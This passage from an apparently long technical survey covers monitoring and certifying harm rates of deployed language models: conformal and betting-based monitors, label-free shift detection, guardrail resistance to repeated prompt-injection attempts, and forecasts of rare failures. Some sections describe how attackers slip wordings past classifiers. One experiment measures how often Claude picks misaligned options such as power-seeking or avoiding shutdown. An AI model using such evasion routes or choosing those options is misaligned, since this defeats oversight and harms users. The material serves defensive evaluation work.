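Kotte also ran adaptive conformal inference on the 16 transfers, with seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. At every step size, the average loss among answered queries exceeded the target in 14 transfers. At the main step size of 0.01, the other two transfers had no answered queries.

We may not learn much about the method from this result, because the printed update appears to have the wrong sign. It adds γ × (alpha − loss) to the confidence required before the system answers a query, so when errors are too frequent, the required confidence falls and the system answers more. Gibbs and Candès use the same sign, but they apply it to the permitted error level, where a lower value means more caution. Kotte's explanation and pseudocode both match the printed formula.

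The reported results are consistent with an update that moves in the wrong direction. In 8 of the 16 transfers, the system declined at most 10% of queries even though the average loss among its answers was between 43% and 73%. A correct update would have kept raising the confidence required to answer. But in an earlier run with a milder shift, the method reduced the number of violations from 15 in 25 to 1 in 25, so the code may differ from the formula. Kotte plans to release the code on publication. Until someone checks it, the 14 failures are weak evidence against adaptive conformal inference.

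A correct update might also have missed the target, because it controls the loss averaged over all queries, with refusals counted as zero, while the target applied only to answered queries. Suppose half of the answers are wrong at every confidence score. The method then settles at answering 20% of queries, which makes the average loss over all queries 10%, but half of the answers it gives are still wrong.

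### Betting that the risk has risen

The operator can also leave the system as it is and watch for excess risk. This needs a test that stays valid however often the operator looks. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the betting argument from Adaptive Learn Then Test, but bet against the hypothesis that the system is still safe. The wealth again starts at 1, and each scored reply multiplies it by

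1 + λ × (L − alpha)

where the bet λ lies between 0 and 1/alpha. While the expected loss on every query stays at or below alpha, the wealth reaches 1/delta with probability at most delta, so the operator can raise an alarm at that level. The traffic may change in any way, and the operator needs no access to the model's internals.

With an alpha of 1% and a delta of 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. If the harm rate jumps to 4.06%, the best bet is about 3.1. A harmful reply then roughly quadruples the wealth, and a harmless one reduces it by 3%. The alarm sounds after about 130 scored replies on average, about five of them harmful.

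That figure assumes the wealth is still 1 when the rate jumps. If the same bettor first sees 1,000 replies at a harm rate of 0.59%, the wealth shrinks to almost nothing, and the alarm takes about 990 replies instead of 130. Timans and colleagues show in general that the delay grows with the time before the change and shrinks as the violation gets larger. They therefore set each bet from recent losses and bet nothing while the average of those losses is below the limit.

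The experiments covered image classifiers and a ship's turbine, not language models. Simply comparing the running average loss with the limit caused many false alarms. The betting method had the shortest delays of the methods that kept false alarms under control.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, want an alarm only for harmful changes. They use the calibration data to compute an upper bound on the risk, then compute a lower bound on the live risk that remains valid however often the operator checks it. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. In one test with handwritten digits, shifting the digits raised a network's error rate enough to trigger the alarm, while some other distortions did not.

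When the traffic keeps drifting, the method tests the average risk since launch, so a long period of low risk can hide a recent increase. For example, if the harm rate jumps to 4.06% after 10,000 replies at 0.59%, it takes about 1,340 more replies for the average just to reach 1%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every query and raising an alarm when any of the tests does, which keeps old evidence from delaying detection. This weakens the false-alarm guarantee to only an average time to a false alarm of at least 1/delta queries, which is 20 queries for a delta of 0.05. To get at least 100,000 queries between false alarms, the operator must set delta to 0.00001. This raises the average delay in the example above from 130 scored replies to about 450.

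### A monitor that answered nothing

Kotte built a monitor that decides whether to answer. For each possible threshold, it keeps an upper bound, valid over time, on the average loss, and it answers only at a threshold whose bound is below the target. It never exceeded the target on the 16 transfers, but only because it could not certify a threshold in any of them and so declined every query.

The monitor declined all of these queries, although the minimum derived earlier required it to decline only 33% to 82% of them. The additional refusals came from imperfect confidence scores and the margin in the bound. The monitor did answer queries when the targets were easier. For example, when Ministral moved from news to social media with a target of 40%, the monitor answered 56% of queries and stayed within the target.

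The monitor needs the loss on every query, including those it declines, so the system has to write a reply to each one and someone has to score it even if no user sees it. Kotte argues that no method can do without this information, because an adversary could make the first reply the system sends a bad one. But this argument relies only on a reply's loss being unavailable before the reply is sent, which is still true when someone scores every reply afterwards. It therefore doesn't show that a method needs the losses on declined queries.

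The monitor's guarantee avoids this problem by bounding a different quantity, the average expected loss over all queries that score above a threshold, including those the system declined. If traffic gets worse just after the system starts to answer, users can receive replies that are much worse than that average.

### What users receive before the alarm

These methods react only to measured losses, so harmful replies reach users before the alarm. The table shows this for the betting method with an alpha of 1% and a delta of 0.05. It assumes the best case, in which the bet suits the new harm rate and the wealth is 1 when the rate changes.

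| New harm rate | Scored replies before the alarm (average) | Harmful replies sent if all are scored | Harmful replies sent if 1 in 100 is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 840 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 4.06% | 130 | 5 | 530 |
| 10% | 27 | 3 | 270 |

Small increases in risk cause more harm before the alarm than large ones because they take much longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected detection delay is inversely related to the size of the increase.

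If reviewers need a day to score the sample, a service with a million queries a day and a harmful-reply rate of 4.06% sends about 41,000 more harmful replies during that day. An automatic judge removes this delay, but its error rate may change on unfamiliar traffic, so an operator who corrects the judge with human labels needs new labels from the live traffic.

### Detecting a shift without labels

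An alarm can come sooner if it does not depend on observed losses. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores that four safety classifiers gave to incoming queries. The test needs no labels and compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that score, and it raises an alarm when the largest difference between the two shares passes a limit.

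Each test stream began with 500 harmless queries and then switched to 300 queries from a different source, mostly harmful ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm came after the switch and a matching harmless stream set off no alarm. Most of the other runs failed because the alarm came too early, and no run missed the change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 queries. The table gives average delays, in queries, for three of the five kinds of change.

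| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful queries | Harmful queries in Singlish | Public jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 |

These delays apply to a sudden and complete switch. In a simulation where a constant share of queries was harmful, that share had to reach 20% before the test detected it at least 80% of the time. At 20%, detection took about 365 queries. A test that adds up small deviations over time detected a share of 4% after about 930 queries, but Leong got conflicting results on how often that test gives false alarms in varied traffic.

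Varied traffic was also a problem for the main test, whose false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless queries that included code and creative writing. Recalibrating the limit on that mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong points out that the test detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. It would raise an alarm even if the classifier correctly flagged every new harmful query. The harm rate can also rise without any change in the scores, for instance if attackers find wordings that the classifier rates as harmless. An alarm is a reason to start scoring replies, but the absence of one is not evidence that the certificate still holds.

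The alarm also does not restore coverage. Leong tried to do so by reweighting the calibration data after an alarm, but for three of the four classifiers this had almost no effect. The old and new queries were so easy to tell apart that every weight fell to its minimum. For Llama Guard 3, coverage on paraphrased queries had dropped from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting added only 1.5 percentage points. Compressing the text representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised its coverage on jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not test this compression on the other kinds of change.

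### When the provider updates the model

A certificate applies to one model version, so it can become void even if the traffic stays the same, for example when a provider replaces or adjusts the model without changing its name. As with a change of prompt, reweighting cannot help. A monitor that scores only incoming queries, like Leong's, would not detect the change, but one based on the losses of live replies would respond to an increase in harm, whatever its cause, with the delays described above.

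The operator can rerun a fixed set of queries every day to help find the cause. If the losses on this set rise, the model or the judge has changed. If they stay the same while live losses rise, the traffic has probably changed. The judge may also be a hosted model that its provider updates, so the operator can check it by having it rescore stored replies.

Such a set detects only large changes in harm. With 300 queries, a rise in the harm rate from 0.59% to 4.06% increases the expected number of harmful replies from about 2 to about 12, which is easy to notice. A rise to 1.2% increases it only to between 3 and 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A change in the length of replies or in the share of refusals often shows up sooner, but it shows only that the model has changed, not whether it is more harmful.

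If the provider offers fixed versions of the model, the operator can stay on one and certify the prompt on the next before switching. Certifying twelve updates a year requires the same correction as testing twelve candidate prompts. Dividing a delta of 0.05 by twelve raises the number of clean replies needed to certify a 1% harm rate from 299 to 546 per update.

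## Repeated attempts and users who respond to the deployment

The prompt did not cause the changes in traffic considered so far, but users also react to what the operator deploys. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, and a friendlier prompt may attract different people.

### A hundred attempts at the same request

If 1% of attacks get past a guardrail, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A correct certificate at 1% can therefore still offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

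Real attempts are rarely independent, because a rephrased request still asks for the same thing. Write p for the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. Averaged over requests, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

E[1 − (1 − p)^N]

If p is 1% for every request, the chance of at least one harmful output in 100 attempts is 63%. If p is 10% for a tenth of requests and zero for the rest, the chance is 10%. If 1% of requests always succeed and the others never do, it is 1%, and repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. The harm rate per query is 1% in all three cases, so a certificate for single queries can't distinguish them. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 63%.

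Jawad and colleagues measured how well guardrail prompts block repeated attempts, including a prompt from CRISP, their search method that certifies prompts as it writes them. They drew 30 random attacks from the BIPIA test set and tried up to 100 altered versions of each, using the same versions against every prompt. An attack succeeded if the guardrail, run on gpt-4o-mini, let at least one version through. The table compares the results with those expected if the attempts were independent. The single-attempt rates come from the full test set of 294 attacks, and the last column gives exact 95% intervals for 24 and 2 successes in 30.

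| Source of the prompt | Missed in one attempt | Expected if attempts were independent | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2, 40 attempts | 37% | nearly 100% | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| GEPA, 100 attempts | 33% | nearly 100% | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| CRISP certified at 10%, 100 attempts | 2% | 87% | at most 7% | 1% to 22% |

MIPROv2 and GEPA are optimizers that maximize average accuracy. The CRISP prompt resisted repeated attempts far better than their prompts did, by a gap too large for chance to explain. The attempts against it also appear to be strongly correlated, since independent attempts would have defeated it 87% of the time. Some of its resistance comes from strictness, because it also blocked 42% of harmless documents.

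The experiment doesn't establish that the CRISP prompt's miss rate stays below 10% under repeated attempts. Because two attacks succeeded, the operator would need 61 attacks instead of 30 to show this at 95% confidence. Jawad and colleagues call the test a diagnostic, since their guarantee covers only single attempts. The attacks also did not adapt to the guardrail's answers.

### What a certificate should count

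An operator can certify protection against repeated attempts by treating a whole series of attempts as one case. For example, a case could be an attack goal with 100 attempts, with a loss of 1 if any attempt succeeds. The attempts can be correlated in any way, provided the goals are drawn independently. With 29 goals and no successes, the exact upper bound on the probability that a goal succeeds within 100 attempts is just under 10%. The test takes 2,900 queries, and the certificate covers only attackers who choose their attempts in the same way as the test.

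For ordinary harm, the natural unit may be the user. Suppose every user sends 20 queries a month and 0.1% of replies are harmful. The share of users who receive at least one harmful reply that month could be as low as 0.1%, if the users who receive harmful replies receive nothing else, or as high as 2%, if no user receives more than one. The operator can estimate this share by drawing users at random and scoring a month of replies for each. If none of 299 sampled users received a harmful reply, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of users are affected.

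Counting users gives a person who sends two queries the same weight as one who sends 2,000. This suits an operator who wants to know how many people the service harms, but not one worried about attackers, who can open many accounts.

Conversations fall in between. They suit harms that build up over several turns, such as a chatbot gradually coming to agree with a user's delusion. They are also harder to reuse than single queries when the prompt changes. An operator can rerun a stored single query under the new prompt, but in a stored conversation the user's second message responds to a reply that the new prompt might never have produced.

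### Forecasting rare failures

Many queries raise the chance of at least one harmful reply, just as repeated attempts do, even if no user tries twice. For severe harms, the operator may care whether any harmful reply occurs among millions. To show with 95% confidence that a million queries have at most a 5% chance of producing one, an operator would need about 58 million test replies, none of them harmful. Even large developers cannot measure very rare failures directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays real conversations with a new model, and reports that it cannot measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

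Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from smaller samples instead. They use the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful reply even if none appears in one attempt. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test sample, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probability of one specific harmful text from the model.
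2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(ln(1/p)), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000.

For example, suppose the line gives an elicitation probability p of 0.01% for the top query in 100 and 0.1% for the top query in 1,000. ln(1/p) falls by a quarter between these two points. Because the line is straight, ln(1/p) falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then about 0.6% for the top query in 10,000, 2% for the top query in 100,000, and 5% for the top query in a million.

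Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries about each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the results for up to 90,000, mostly using the probability of a specific text or keyword. They also forecast the probability of at least one harmful reply across up to 500,000 queries.

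In a further experiment, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave an assistant various jobs and personalities, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions under each. One option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The forecast predicted how likely Claude would be to choose that option under the worst prompt, which an average over many operators' prompts does not show.

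The table shows average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
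| Chance of at least one harmful reply (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of the misaligned option, system prompts | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned option likelier than not | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line is clearly more accurate than the bell curve, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The errors varied widely, and 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. About a third underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The small error for the worst system prompt is encouraging, but a model's choices between two written options may not predict what it does in open-ended work.

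These forecasts assume that the line continues beyond the data. Extreme value theory gives some support for this, because the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three types of distribution, and one of them, the Gumbel, produces such a line. But a sample of 1,000 queries may not reach far enough into the tail to show which type applies. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always defeats the model's safety training. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and its existence can't be inferred from the other queries. Across 100,000 deployed queries, there is an 86% chance that the phrase appears at least once.

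A distribution-free bound avoids this error because it is a much weaker claim. A sample of 1,000 queries with no harmful replies supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful replies, which allows up to 300 in 100,000. The forecast is useful for deciding where to look for failures, but it is not a guarantee. It has no error margin, and Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt or queries that differ from the test sample.

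*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates small probabilities without extrapolating. It measures the risk of a single query by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correcting for how much more likely each harmful reply is from that version than from the original. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most operators don't have.

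*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior using only the model's replies. The method splits a rare event into stages. For example, if one query in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, then one query in 100 produces a very long reply. At each stage, the method generates new queries near those that reached the previous stage. The experiments measured runaway length and repetition, not harm, on queries assembled by a mathematical procedure. Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

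### Choosing a prompt also chooses the users

Prompt Risk Control runs every candidate prompt on the same calibration queries. The comparison is fair only if each prompt would receive the same traffic. A tax assistant and a companion persona would receive different traffic, even if they run on the same model.

Suppose a company calibrates a companion persona on its general query log, where 2% of queries come from people in emotional distress. The persona gives harmful replies to 10% of those queries and to 0.1% of the rest, so its measured harm rate is 0.3%. After launch, the persona attracts lonely users, and 20% of its queries come from people in distress. The harm rate rises to 2.1%, seven times the measured rate, even though the model answers each query as before.

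A prompt's risk is still the average of the expected loss ℓ(p, q), but the queries q now come from a distribution D(p) that depends on the prompt p. Researchers call this performative because deploying the system changes the data it receives.

There is some evidence about the size of the effect for general chatbots. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations users had held with GPT-5.2, then did the same with conversations users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the rates in the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test environment and the real product caused larger errors, including one by a factor of 21.

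A factor of 2.5 would raise a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.25%, which would break a 1% limit. The factor would probably be larger for a change of persona, since both models served as general assistants. The comparison can't separate users' reactions from changes that would have happened anyway, such as seasonal ones. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for data that change for both reasons.

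### Performative risk control

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calibrate a threshold when people react to it. They assume that moving the threshold shifts the distribution of losses under any fixed decision rule by at most γ times the size of the move. If γ is 0.2, people's reactions to a move of 0.1 can change the average loss by at most two percentage points.

The method begins at a threshold so strict that the loss is zero, then loosens it in rounds. For a filter that releases replies scoring below t, each round collects new data at the current threshold and moves to the highest t′ that satisfies

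measured loss at t′ + statistical margin + τ × (t′ − t) ≤ alpha

The last term on the left allows for users' reaction to the change. The operator must choose a τ at least as large as γ. The rounds stop when the threshold barely changes from one round to the next.

Suppose alpha is 5%, the margin is one percentage point, τ is 0.2, and users don't in fact react, so the harm rate is 0.1 × t. The threshold goes from 0 to 0.13, then to 0.22 and 0.28, and approaches 0.40. Without the guard, it would jump straight to 0.40, which would be unsafe if users did react.

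Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta, every threshold deployed during the process has a risk of at most alpha on the traffic it creates. The final risk is also no more than a chosen distance below alpha, so the method doesn't end up needlessly strict. A version for tail measures such as CVaR needs a larger τ, which must be at least ten times γ for the worst 10% of losses.

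The method was tested on a public credit dataset with simulated reactions. The loss was 1 when the system automatically approved an applicant who then fell seriously behind on payments. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to win approval. With a target of 30% and 2,000 applicants per round, the risk stayed within the target when τ exceeded the measured γ of up to 1.38, and for some smaller values of τ. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

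Nobody knows γ before launch, and Li and colleagues suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field. They could check it because they had specified how the applicants would react. Starting by refusing every query is also awkward for a chatbot, because users will soon leave and the service will have no one to learn from.

The method suits a filter threshold better than a system prompt, because prompts have no order from strict to loose and no obvious distance between them to multiply by γ. For example, changing "tax assistant" to "caring friend" alters only two words but could replace most of the users.

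### Feedback covariate shift

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) puts no limit on how strong the reaction can be. It considers an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to design new ones. The new proteins depend on the training data, so they are not exchangeable with it. But the relation between a protein and its measured property stays the same, because nature determines it.

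They reweight the old cases, as for ordinary covariate shift, but here the new frequencies depend on the data. The weight for each old case is therefore computed from the design frequencies that would have resulted if that case and the new one had swapped places. This gives an average guarantee, without a delta, that the prediction set contains the true value with probability at least 1 − alpha, however abruptly the designs respond to the data.

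In return, the engineer has to know or be able to simulate the distribution of new designs for every such exchange. The old data must also cover every design that could arise.

In experiments on fluorescent proteins with a 90% target, coverage was close to 90% and never above 92.4%, but this required wide intervals. When the engineer pushed hard for brighter proteins and had few measurements, many intervals contained every brightness in the dataset. In a second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17% of the most aggressively designed proteins had infinite intervals.

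An operator meets part of this assumption by scoring the calibration queries under the final prompt, which fixes the expected loss on each query. But an operator who writes a companion persona can't calculate the new distribution of queries, because it depends on who signs up. A protein engineer can calculate the distribution of new designs because they choose the recipe that generates them.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Fannjiang and colleagues tested their methods on system prompts, or on language models of any kind.

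### Calibrating after users have reacted

Feedback is hardest to handle when the operator keeps adjusting the system in response to the traffic the system creates. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study whether prediction sets can be valid at the point where retraining no longer changes the model. They write L for the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model. A small error δ in the model shifts the data by up to Lδ, which shifts the next model, and so on. The total error is at most δ/(1 − L), so an L of 0.5 can double the original error and an L of 0.9 can multiply it by ten.

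The data needed to keep the error fixed grows with the square of that factor, to about 4 times as much at an L of 0.5 and 100 times at 0.9. In simulations, the increase was smaller at moderate values of L. A line fitted to the results puts the sample needed at about 200 without feedback and about 530 at an L of 0.5, or 2.6 times as many. If L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee the coverage for every such system without sometimes returning every possible answer.

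In their experiment on credit data with simulated manipulation, the coverage of sets calibrated on old data fell well below the 90% target as the manipulation grew stronger. Retraining the model and then calibrating on fresh data from the deployed model kept coverage near 90%, but the intervals were wider.

An operator who settles on one prompt can avoid the loop and doesn't need to know L. Once users have adjusted to that prompt, their traffic follows an ordinary distribution, and a random sample from it gives an ordinary certificate. Until then, the operator has no valid bound and has to rely on monitoring, perhaps with a stricter filter.

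A limited launch reduces harm during this period, but early users may differ from later ones. Similarly, randomly assigning existing users to several personas shows how they behave with each persona, but not which new users each one would attract.
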